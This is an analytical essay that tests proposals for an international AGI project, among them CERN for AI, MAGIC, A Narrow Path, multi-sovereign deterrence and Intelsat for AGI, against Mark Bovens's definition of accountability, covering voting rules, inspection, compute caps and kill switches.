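# Proposals for an international AGI project and the claim that it would be more accountable

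## The accountability claim and Gary Marcus's CERN for AI

In an international AGI project, several governments would jointly sponsor and oversee the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work as well as people. Nobody has set one up, and private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems today. Since 2017, scientists, campaigners and think tanks have proposed joint projects, usually citing an older international organization as a model, such as CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; or Intelsat, which ran communications satellites on behalf of many governments.

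Supporters expect an international AGI project to pool scarce talent and ease the pressure to race. They also claim that a project run by many governments would answer to more people than a national project or a private laboratory does. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, makes a clear version of this argument in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He argues that AI beyond human ability would expose everyone to danger, so companies and governments should build the most dangerous systems together, in a project "accountable to all of humanity", rather than leave them to a company chasing profit or a government pursuing its own interests.

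The claim that an international AGI project would be more accountable is hard to check without a definition of accountability. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens proposed a testable one in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which concerns the European Union, another case of governments moving power to a joint body. Bovens called accountability one of those "golden concepts that no one can be against" and narrowed it to a relation between an actor, such as an agency or an official, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

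Those consequences range from fines and criminal penalties to a veto over the actor's decisions. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An audit office, for example, typically exposes waste and leaves parliament to act on it. But for Bovens some sanction has to be possible, or the actor is only passing on information. He also doesn't count openness alone as accountability, since publishing documents does not oblige anyone in particular to examine them.

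This already makes trouble for Brundage's phrase, because humanity cannot summon a director and ask questions. Some council, court or inspectorate has to do it on everyone's behalf, and the claim is only as good as that body. Bovens's parts translate into four questions for any proposal:

- Who can inspect the project, which includes demanding explanations as well as seeing records?
- Who votes on what it has done and may do next?
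- Who can stop the work?
- Who can punish the people in charge, or a member government that breaks the rules?

Bovens distinguishes accountability, which involves judging past conduct, from participation, which influences decisions before they are made. A government that votes on next year's research plan is participating. It holds the project to account only if it can also judge last year's work and impose consequences.

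In December 2026 the leading American AI companies largely oversee themselves, under voluntary commitments to one government. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and have set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so by itself it gives nobody the power to punish a company that misses a deadline.

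### Marcus's laboratory and Marcus's agency

Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI on June 7, 2017, at the AI for Good summit in Geneva. He was then a cognitive scientist at New York University and had recently sold a machine-learning company to Uber. He thought AI was getting nowhere near general intelligence, which was close to the opposite of the worry behind most later proposals. He told the audience that software could label pictures, but that the field had made little headway on language, common sense or reasoning.

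Marcus argued from three premises, according to the rough transcript from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunication agency that organized the summit. The first was that general AI would require psychologists, security specialists and several rival schools of programmers to work together. The second was that neither companies nor university labs would build it, because companies concentrated on selling the latest discoveries and the labs were small and worked separately. The third was that AI should be a public good, "not owned by one corporation or eight individuals", in the tidier wording of TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017). He took the number eight from Salil Shetty of Amnesty International, who had just told the same session that eight people held as much wealth as half the world.

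Marcus offered CERN as the model, with thousands of researchers from many countries working on problems that industry might neglect. At the same summit, an official of the World Food Programme asked who would pay. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a CERN for AI would not need immense spending on equipment, and Marcus agreed (Kenny 2017, *Panellists At UN*). The next month Marcus repeated the proposal in the New York Times. In the extracts in New Savanna's *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm* (2017), he envies CERN its "billions of dollars of funding", though the AI version would presumably have spent the money on people, and suggests an international mission to teach machines to read.

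Marcus (2023) recalled in *Controlling AI* that the article drew little response. By then ChatGPT had changed what people worried about, and he had also proposed a different institution. *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, which he wrote with the AI researcher Anka Reuel for The Economist in April 2023, warned of cybercrime, misinformation and new toxins. It called for a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI", a proposal Marcus quoted again in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*. The agency would look for "governance and technical solutions", with guidance from governments, large technology companies, non-profits, universities and the wider public.

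The agency's powers remained undecided. Wright (2023), in *The world's very big AI test*, noted two models in the Economist article, the IAEA and the "softer" International Civil Aviation Organization. The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, whereas the aviation body mainly writes standards for national authorities to apply. Libertarian critics assumed the stronger version. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* raised the prospect of a government that monitors how people use AI and punishes unapproved uses. That objection also bears on accountability, since an inspectorate with real powers would itself need oversight.

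In October 2023 Marcus discussed both institutions in an essay, *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*. The laboratory's purpose was now AI safety, but he kept the 2017 argument that some problems are too complex for individual labs and too unprofitable for companies "driven by profits rather than humanity". He wanted the laboratory to work on present harms as well as the risk of losing control of future machines.

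In Bovens's terms, Marcus's laboratory would be an actor. It would employ scientists and produce research, and somebody would have to hold it to account. His agency would be a forum, or part of one, that set rules for other people's AI and perhaps checked whether they followed them. Readers who confuse the two can easily credit the laboratory with inspection powers that Marcus suggested only for the agency.

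Marcus does not compare either body with a national AGI project. In his speech and his October essay, he compares the laboratory with companies and isolated university labs. He contrasts the agency with uncoordinated national laws, complaining in Fox News' *Do we need a UN for AI?* that 37 countries had passed AI laws in a year, "each of them doing their own thing". His 2023 slides for the International Monetary Fund recommend an agency in every country as well as an international one, so he did not want the international agency to replace national oversight. His work supports the view that public science can serve people where companies will not, but it gives no reason to think that twenty governments would control a laboratory better than one government would.

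It also barely answers the four questions. Neither the speech nor the essay specifies members, a voting rule, a power to halt research or a penalty. Marcus comes closest in *Controlling AI*, where he fears "regulatory capture", meaning rules that entrench the big companies, and asks governments for an approval process before large-scale deployment and independent audits afterwards. He proposed these measures for regulating private AI and did not apply them to the laboratory.

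Some time after the EU launched its InvestAI program in 2025, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) announced a debate on the CERN idea with Marcus among the speakers. In the announcement, the GCSP credits him with floating the idea in 2017 but attributes no newer design to him. It also lists what is still undecided: whether the institution would train frontier models, build socially useful applications or do basic safety research, and whether it would be one site, a network or a fund.

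### What CERN's constitution offers

Twelve European governments founded CERN in 1954 to do physics that none of them could afford alone. Chatham House, the London policy institute, described how CERN was governed when it had 23 member states. Each state sends two delegates to a council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists. Each state has one vote, and the council decides by simple majority. In March 2022 the council suspended Russia's observer status over the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CERN's founding convention bars work for military requirements and obliges the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

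This is a respectable accountability arrangement, because the governments that pay also vote and physicists anywhere can check the science. Much of the council's structure could carry over to AI. Chatham House argues that a broad membership makes it harder for companies to capture the institution, and that equal votes stop any one state from abusing its position. It also counts CERN's legal privileges and immunities as protection from political pressure. But a body that national courts cannot easily reach is harder to punish.

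An international AI project could not publish everything as openly as CERN does. CERN can publish a measurement of the Higgs boson without giving anyone a product or a weapon, but anyone who has a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would make it available to everyone, so Brundage wants security against theft in place before his version of the project pools its most advanced work. But if a laboratory keeps its results secret, outside scientists can't check them as they routinely check CERN's, and only people the members agree to admit can inspect the work.

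Equal voting would also be harder to sustain. States can easily accept one vote each when everyone gets the results anyway. If the results bring commercial or military advantage, the countries supplying most of the money and chips have an obvious reason to want more say. The rival Intelsat model would leave the United States in the lead and give its allies votes. Suspension could also matter more than it does at CERN, where a suspended state can still read the papers. A state suspended from an AI project could lose a great deal, unless it had already copied the weights.

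Limiting the institution to safety research would avoid some of these problems, but Chatham House points out that such a body would probably not own the most capable models and would rely on companies for access to them. It may do good science, but it would be poorly placed to act as a check on the companies unless the law obliged them to cooperate.

### The European version

Meanwhile, the phrase entered EU politics. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, has campaigned under the slogan since 2018, as its *CERN for AI* shows. In her 2024 political guidelines, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen adopted the idea of pooling Europe's AI resources, as CERN had done for physics. At the time, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi was warning that Europe might come to depend entirely on foreign AI models.

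The International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, then proposed a much larger version of the idea. The summary of its 2024 report, *CERN for AI*, opens with economic performance, security against outside threats and trustworthy AI, and with Europe's lag behind the United States and China. Two of its staff, Reddel and Pataki, asked in a companion article, *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, for some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips on at most five campuses, so that Europe could compete with the leading companies by 2026. Russell and Marcus, by contrast, had agreed that the equipment would not cost much. Reddel and Pataki promise an institute built for "societal, not shareholder, value" but also a shareholder system that pays dividends from commercial models. The two may be compatible if the shareholders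 are mostly governments, but dividends give the members a financial reason to hurry.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the think tank's blueprint, does far better than Marcus on the question of who votes. It proposes a board of member representatives and two independent expert boards, one for oversight of the mission and the other for scaling and deployment. The experts would advise, and the member countries would keep ultimate control. The first members would be EU and EEA states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and the project would cost €30–35 billion over three years. This could be a real gain in accountability for citizens of those countries, but someone in Nigeria or Indonesia would have about as little say over the project as over an American company.

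Even this version has been losing out to plans that only add computing capacity. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the AI researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens argued that Europe needs a single research center, not just scattered investments in computing, and warned against diluting or repackaging the CERN idea. The EU's plans in 2026 include AI "gigafactories", but these are large computing centers, not a joint laboratory with a common mission.

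### A distraction, or a plan nobody has written

Some campaigners for AI safety think the idea of a CERN for AI draws effort away from a treaty. They argue that the version governments might fund, a new public laboratory trying to catch up with the companies, would add a competitor and do little for safety. To help, the project would need the leading companies to pause and merge, and the campaigners see no sign that the companies would agree. They would rather have governments ban certain dangerous kinds of AI now and then create an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. Their argument assumes that the difficulty lies much more in enforcement and political will than in a shortage of research.

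Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, unintentionally gave them some support at Davos in January 2026. An interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so", he answered, adding that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came near. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange. The question assumed that the other companies were willing, but the difficulty is getting them to agree.

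The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a design that combines a treaty with a laboratory. An inspectorate would let countries accumulate large amounts of computing power only if they signed verifiable commitments, backed by chip import restrictions. A CERN for AI would train the frontier models in one facility and share them under the inspectorate's supervision. The laboratory would therefore answer to an outside forum that could penalize it, which CERN itself lacks. The treaty would still have to come first, so the objectors are right about the order.

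Brundage locates the obstacle elsewhere. When a student at Berkeley asked him why a CERN for AI was controversial, he talked about its going against some parties' interests. Afterwards he decided that this had been the wrong answer, and that the biggest blocker is the lack of a detailed plan that deals with feasibility and with corporate and national incentives. His own sketch has a small but growing coalition of companies and countries work through four steps:

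1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centers.
2. Speed up safety research and agree on a plan for going beyond human-level AI.
3. Carry out that plan.
4. Distribute reduced versions of the resulting systems around the world.

A large lead over everyone else would let the project slow down when safety required it.

Brundage's most concrete proposals concern inspection. Staff would know who has the power to change a model's goals, whistleblowers would have strong channels, and outsiders would learn quickly of any false statement by the leadership. The project would investigate every security incident and replace its leaders if necessary. Brundage warns that splitting technical secrets among teams to limit leaks may make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. The US National Security Agency could test the project's defenses, but the project might then become, or appear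 to become, an arm of American intelligence. He also notes that the label "CERN for AI" doesn't specify how the project would make decisions. Until that is settled, it is unclear who would decide to replace the leaders.

His diagnosis only partly answers the treaty campaigners. A good plan helps governments that are willing to act but do not know how. If the companies and the two leading AI powers each expect to do better alone, the plan has to change their incentives. In that case, the answer he gave the student was not so wrong. Brundage proposes that the coalition start small and draw others in. MAGIC, which its supporters also describe as a CERN for AI, would make it illegal to compete.

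## MAGIC and A Narrow Path, which would permit one laboratory and ban its rivals

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe it as exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. Marcus's laboratory would have worked alongside the companies, which could have carried on if it had gone wrong. Because MAGIC would have no rivals, it matters much more who could correct it.

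Hausenloy and colleagues think it is too late to audit a model after a company has trained it, as many oversight proposals suggest, because an advanced system might improve rapidly during training. They note that governments regulate biological weapons without first letting someone build them. They want supervisors to watch training constantly and abort it at signs of danger. They conclude that one facility should do all such training and that governments should forbid it everywhere else.

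Inside the facility, researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, and try to match them with safer designs. They would build more capable models only after proving those designs safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and general-purpose systems would come later. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they lack substantial evidence for the safer designs. They also warn that a technique for getting more out of small models could make the largest ones far more capable if it leaked.

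The collective part is a treaty open to every country, which the United States and China might champion. Members would share MAGIC's discoveries and, eventually, the profits from automating work. That is a serious offer to countries without a leading AI company, which can do little today about foreign firms whose products may harm them. But a country can share the profits without having any say over the project.

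### How members would enforce the ban

Hausenloy and colleagues would limit the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). They chose computing power because it depends on chips, which are physical and easier to find than data or algorithms. Enforcement would go roughly like this:

1. Governments set two limits. Above the lower "Frontier Threshold", developers face closer monitoring, reporting duties and regular audits at home. Above the higher "Horizon Threshold", training is illegal by default. The suggested ceiling is 10^24 FLOP.
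2. Each member orders the cloud-computing companies on its territory to block larger training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to need no new monitoring at home, since the providers already track the size of big jobs.
3. Members verify that the others are enforcing the rule, which may require physical access to data centers.
4. Members track advanced chips, for example in a "chip directory". They refuse to export the chips, their designs and the equipment for making them to countries that stay out or break the rules.
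5. The limit comes down as better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power.

MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP dates from 2023, when that was around the size of ChatGPT, according to ControlAI. Training compute has been growing about 4.5 times a year, according to *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 proposal that builds on MAGIC. At that rate, it grows about ninetyfold in three years. The Intelsat proposal sets its limit at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

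Adopting the old number now would therefore affect existing models as well as future ones. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft companion treaty with the same ceiling. It would prohibit developing, deploying, possessing or using systems above the limit, so governments would have to take products away from people who already use them.

Step five is also harder than it looks. The 2026 proposal estimates that better training methods and better ways of using finished models together yield about ten times more capability each year from the same hardware. If that held for three years, 10^21 FLOP would achieve what had taken 10^24. In Miotti's draft, 10^21 is the lower threshold, where regulation begins. Lowering the ceiling to keep pace would restrict many developers whom MAGIC's planners promised to leave alone, and it would still miss improvements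 that users make after training.

### Who could check MAGIC

Miotti's treaty and the MAGIC paper propose a good deal of inspection, but nearly all of it applies to parties other than MAGIC. States would report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips and would negotiate a protocol for independent evaluators to work within their borders. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest broad participation in the moratorium but "narrow participation in the most advanced research". They argue that countries would still have reasons to join without access to the internal research. A member government could therefore help enforce MAGIC's monopoly without being able to see what MAGIC was doing.

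The MAGIC paper says smaller states could "meaningfully influence" the direction of AI, but it contains no voting rule. Miotti's treaty provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds and the treaty's operation. The articles on the conference do not specify how it would make decisions. If two members disagreed over what the treaty meant, they would negotiate or choose another peaceful way to settle the dispute, and no court would have automatic jurisdiction.

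MAGIC would largely hold the power to stop work, and its researchers would halt if they could not prove a system safe. Scientists who leaked secrets and countries that broke the moratorium would face penalties, but neither text provides a way to dismiss a reckless director. In Bovens's terms, MAGIC would be a strong forum for judging everyone else's AI but a weakly supervised actor itself.

The explicit promise of democracy comes from another companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), which first appeared with Akash Wasil as co-author. It says MAGIC would "allow the world to have democratic oversight" of the most dangerous AI, but offers little mechanism for this. World leaders and AI experts would decide when further development was safe, and citizens would have only the influence they already have over their leaders. Citizens have some influence in Britain but very little in China,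 which *Taking control* counts among the major AI powers that would have to agree.

The paper also cites an American poll in which 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, and a British poll that ControlAI commissioned, in which 78% supported a "global watchdog". These results are good reasons for a politician to act, but they are weaker evidence of support for MAGIC, since a watchdog inspects other people's laboratories and MAGIC would also run a laboratory of its own.

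*Taking control* is much more critical of the companies. It criticizes the "responsible scaling policy", a voluntary document in which a company sets out the tests and safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Miotti objects that the company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, that nobody outside the company enforces the policy, and that the company may drop it if a competitor seems dangerous enough. He would make developers prove to a regulator that a system is safe before they build it.

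MAGIC would struggle to pass the same test. It would set the ceiling for everyone else, certify the national regulators below the ceiling, and do the only research above it. Under Miotti's treaty, an international agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely, so it would be assessing its own evidence. Its staff might do this scrupulously, but a company's staff might too, and Miotti rightly does not accept that assurance from companies.

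MAGIC's planners could have divided these jobs among separate bodies, as Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues did in their 2024 *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. That proposal would also confine very high-risk AI to an international joint laboratory, but it separates the laboratory from a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, and a mechanism for settling disputes. Such a council could at least refuse the laboratory's request to go further.

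*Taking control* adds an emergency "kill switch". Governments would monitor AI development, raise an alarm when risks passed an agreed level, and then stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would also hold drills, such as getting OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. This is the paper's most practical idea. But the drills concern companies, and MAGIC would maintain the infrastructure. For the switch to work as a check on MAGIC, somebody outside MAGIC would need to control it.

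### Secrecy against oversight

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be among the most secure facilities on Earth. Its systems would not connect to outside networks. Staff would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and each group would know only its own part of the work. Staff would also sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would bar them from similar work after they left.

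MAGIC's security precautions are reasonable, because anyone who stole the model weights would have everything the moratorium was meant to keep from them. But almost every precaution also makes it harder to check whether management is behaving well. Brundage had already worried that outsiders might be unable to trust a compartmentalized project, and many insiders at MAGIC would be unable to vouch for it either.

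Suppose a researcher at MAGIC believed that her superiors were hiding a failed safety test. Miotti's treaty obliges states to protect whistleblowers who report dangerous practices to the state where they occur or to a trusted international agency. The agency might be the one she wanted to report, which would leave only the host country. Hausenloy and colleagues mention Singapore as a possible site, so much could depend on whether Singapore's officials were willing to confront the consortium. It could also depend on whether the prison clause made an exception for talking to them, though the MAGIC paper mentions none.

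Qualified inspectors would also be hard to find, because MAGIC would hire the world's leading AI researchers and restrict what they could do afterwards. Companies working below the ceiling would still train some competent people, but none of them could legally have worked on the systems that mattered most.

The planners concede much of this. They accept that including more countries may weaken security, that centralizing research could slow it down, and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. To make research more flexible, they suggest an alternative: a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Although this would mean more sites to guard, it would also be the best accountability measure in the paper, because scientists in one laboratory could check another's results without publishing them.

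MAGIC also leaves aside political feasibility and the laws that a ban would need. Its historical examples, the Montreal Protocol and the Manhattan Project, don't resolve these questions, because neither was a secret laboratory that answered to many governments. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can phase out a dangerous product, in that case the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and Soviet spies obtained information about the bomb's design despite the US military's strict secrecy.

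### A Narrow Path puts the ban first

Miotti founded and directs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. A year after MAGIC it published a broader plan. Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), in *A Narrow Path*, the last two being forum names, took the risk of human extinction as given and asked what would hold it off for at least 20 years. According to *A Narrow Path*'s executive summary, governments would proceed in three phases:

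- Phase 0, "Safety": countries immediately adopt laws and set up institutions to prevent the development of AI that people can't control. The aim is that nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, for 20 years.
- Phase 1, "Stability": international institutions keep those measures from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret work by a government or private group.
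- Phase 2, "Flourishing": scientists learn to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that stays under human control.

Besides limiting the size of training runs, the first phase of A Narrow Path would ban AI systems that substantially improve other AI systems, can reliably escape human control, or pursue open-ended goals of their own. This partly addresses the problem that better algorithms pose for MAGIC, though a regulator can measure computing power much more easily than it can recognize an open-ended goal.

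The reach of such a ban depends on its definitions. One reader of the announcement called the rule against AI improving other AI too unpopular to implement. The authors answered that it covers only "found systems", meaning those developers find through mathematical optimization, not ordinary software. Another reader replied that this describes nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. That reader seems right, and the breadth matters for accountability because the officials who interpret the phrase would have power over most of the industry.

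A Narrow Path mainly adds an order of work to MAGIC. Governments would establish international oversight before scientists began laying the foundations for transformative AI, so the overseers could have years of practice before the stakes were highest. The plan also calls for states to coordinate the response rather than have a single power impose it. Both are improvements, but the executive summary does not name a council, a voting rule or a court. It promises an oversight system "that does not collapse over time", but a system can last a long time without being accountable to anyone.

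The plan includes a joint research body called GUARD, so it belongs with MAGIC as well as with the proposals for a pause. One comment under the announcement compared the core idea to a Manhattan Project with long-term international stability and a ban on competitors. Another suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to win over industry and get results sooner. Shareholders would ask questions about the project, but they would also want a return well before the 20 years were up.

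A reader made a better suggestion in the comments, which was to give the kill switch to the regulator and let companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. The developer and the computing provider lose money when a model is shut down, so they may hesitate to do it themselves. The proposal would separate the power to shut down a model from the power to punish misuse of the switch. Bovens's definition requires this separation, and MAGIC lacks it.

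ControlAI then turned to national legislation. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes draft bills for Britain and the United States, along with measures that a country could pass immediately:

- a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence
- a ban on dangerous abilities that could lead to it, such as hacking and automated AI research
- a duty on companies to show, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden abilities
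- a licensing system

None of these needs a joint laboratory. A national licensing office would also answer to a parliament that can summon its head and courts that can overturn its decisions, both of which GUARD would have to build from nothing. However, a national office can only license AI in one country.

### A ban with no laboratory

Other campaigners propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which, unlike MAGIC, makes no exception for an international project. Governments would pause AI when public safety institutes find that its risks have become unacceptable, as Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* explains.

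Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, drafted a full treaty along similar lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on prohibition and verification. It starts from the premise that nobody can reliably explain why an AI system made a particular choice, or adjust its weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. If this is right, it matters little which country or international body runs the laboratory. MAGIC's director could explain all her own decisions to the member states and still be unable to tell them what the model would do next.

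Verification would go beyond counting chips. MIRI's *Summary* of its broader plan includes restricting the publication of algorithms that would make superintelligence much cheaper to build, and trying to steer key researchers toward safer work. Supervising people and ideas in this way closes some of the gaps in a compute limit, but it ought to make a liberal democracy uncomfortable. The treaty's drafters acknowledge some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the risk is greater on the present course. They also accept that verification could expose sensitive information and that the world would go without some useful AI.

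An inspectorate is attractive on accountability grounds because it has less power to abuse. Corrupt inspectors could ignore violations or harass a rival's industry, but they would not control the world's most powerful AI. The weakness is that states could cheat. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* notes that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while running a secret weapons program of about 40,000 people. Western intelligence learned only from defectors that the program was about ten times larger than it had estimated. A chip factory is harder to hide than a germ laboratory, but that advantage shrinks each year if dangerous models keep needing less hardware.

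### Letting a minority of members stop the work

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* returns to the idea of a central project and tries to make it safe to have one. It proposes an international organization that would gather most of the world's advanced computing power at a few sites and supervise all research above a threshold. Like MAGIC, it holds that states should not race to build the most dangerous AI. It also borrows another proposal's idea that countries will deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

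The main novelty is that member states, not just the organization, could shut down computing equipment remotely, and a minority of them acting together would be enough. The author suggests a threshold of around 30% as an illustration, which would let 12 of 40 states stop the work against the wishes of the other 28 and the management. The threshold is meant to be low enough that a majority can't shield a dangerous project, but high enough that a handful of states can't abuse the switch. The author allows that it might end up above 50%, in which case a minority could no longer force a shutdown.

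A single state could stop the work only by force. The sites would be in remote areas so that a country with missiles could destroy one without killing many people nearby. The author calls this the ultimate check on an organization that someone has captured. Only the United States, China and perhaps a dozen other countries could use it, while a country like Uruguay would have only its share of the 30%. A government that bombed a site on another country's territory would also risk other countries disagreeing that the case was extreme.

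The less dramatic parts of the proposal do more for accountability. It borrows from the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled the heavy industries of countries that had recently been at war. A strong executive could make quick decisions, but a parliament could dismiss it. Member states would appoint the leaders for fixed terms, and national authorities would monitor the operation continuously. A state that broke the rules would first lose access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Harsher penalties would need more votes. Unlike MAGIC's texts, the proposal specifies who inspects, who votes, who stops the work and who punishes, and it allows the people in charge to be punished.

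The off switches again put secrecy and oversight in conflict. MAGIC's planners wanted sensitive systems cut off from outside networks, but a switch that governments can operate from abroad needs some connection to the site. A hacker who gained control of the switch could shut down much of the world's advanced AI. The risk is probably worth taking, because operators can restart a data center after a false alarm but can't recall a stolen model.

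## Intelsat for AGI, a project led by the United States with votes for its allies

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. Instead it shared ownership and votes with its allies through Intelsat. Unlike MAGIC, Intelsat had a voting rule, and it held a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar, tells this history and suggests that a joint AGI project could copy the arrangement. The paper was published by Forethought, the research group where MacAskill is a senior fellow.

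In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. They proposed a moon landing and a global satellite network. The telephone company AT&T was already planning a network, but officials expected it to serve only rich countries. They wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union won them over. In 1962 Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act, which set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

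American negotiators kept the talks away from the United Nations, where they expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. They also insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but didn't have the technology, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get. The parties signed interim agreements in August 1964, only two years after the Act. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

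The allies accepted American dominance partly because the interim agreements provided for a renegotiation. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition. Intelsat later lost business to domestic and regional satellites and then to fiber-optic cables, and its members privatized it in 2001.

### How Intelsat's members voted

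The 1964 *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) created a governing committee. Each member's votes equalled its percentage share of the costs, and negotiators had estimated these shares from international telephone traffic. The committee tried to agree unanimously. If it failed, a simple majority of votes decided ordinary matters, and the United States had a majority by itself.

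For fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, the votes in favor had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points. In practice, this required the United States' votes plus 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European votes. But if the committee was deadlocked for 60 days over certain satellite, budget, contract or launch decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but could not block them if the other three allies sided with the United States.

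In its 2025 report, Forethought puts the initial US share at 60.1% and says it could never fall below 50.5%, because new members could take no more than 17% of the total. These figures are inconsistent, since reducing 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, just short of a majority. The treaty's annex lists the US share as 61.0%, which would fall to 50.6%. Forethought probably transposed two digits, but it is right that the United States was guaranteed a majority.

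Dilution also weakened the Europeans in a way the report does not mention. Once new members held enough of their 17%, they could supply the extra 12.5 points, and the United States could pass even important decisions without any of the original European members. This may not have happened often, since the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

COMSAT had an awkward double role. It managed the system for the committee, and it also cast the American votes on the committee, so the manager held 61% of the votes on the body that supervised it. The treaty and its companion agreement partly made up for this:

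- COMSAT had to give any committee member the information needed to do the job.
- Contracts above $500,000 and COMSAT's own fee as manager needed the extra 12.5 points.
- The committee could not meet unless members with at least 8.5 points joined the American representative.

This was a forum by Bovens's standard, though an unequal one. The allies could demand explanations and withhold money but could not dismiss the manager.

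The definitive agreement, which appears in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), went much further than the 40% cap. Its board could pass a substantive decision with the approval of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first route by itself but needed three other governors to block the second, so it had lost its veto as well as its majority. All member states also gained seats in an assembly where each had one vote and could bring complaints.

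### From the precedent to a proposal

In the 2025 report, Hadshar and MacAskill claim that Intelsat is a promising model if governments want a joint AGI project. They leave open whether governments should build AGI together, and allow that centralizing the work might be both undesirable and avoidable.

MacAskill went further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). He tentatively judges an international project feasible and desirable, and sketches one, including a draft treaty. He describes the note as work in progress on a line of research he does not plan to pursue, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He adds in a footnote that he has grown more hesitant since first writing it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to produce AI that does what its developers intend.

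He defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, at any level of expertise, and more cheaply. Taken literally, that includes plumbing and surgery as well as mental work.

"Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later, though Taiwan could still buy in. He divides the equity as follows:

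- The United States gets 52%.
- The eight other founders get 15% between them.
- Countries in good standing get 10%, half of it in equal amounts per country and half by population.
- Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23% in stages.

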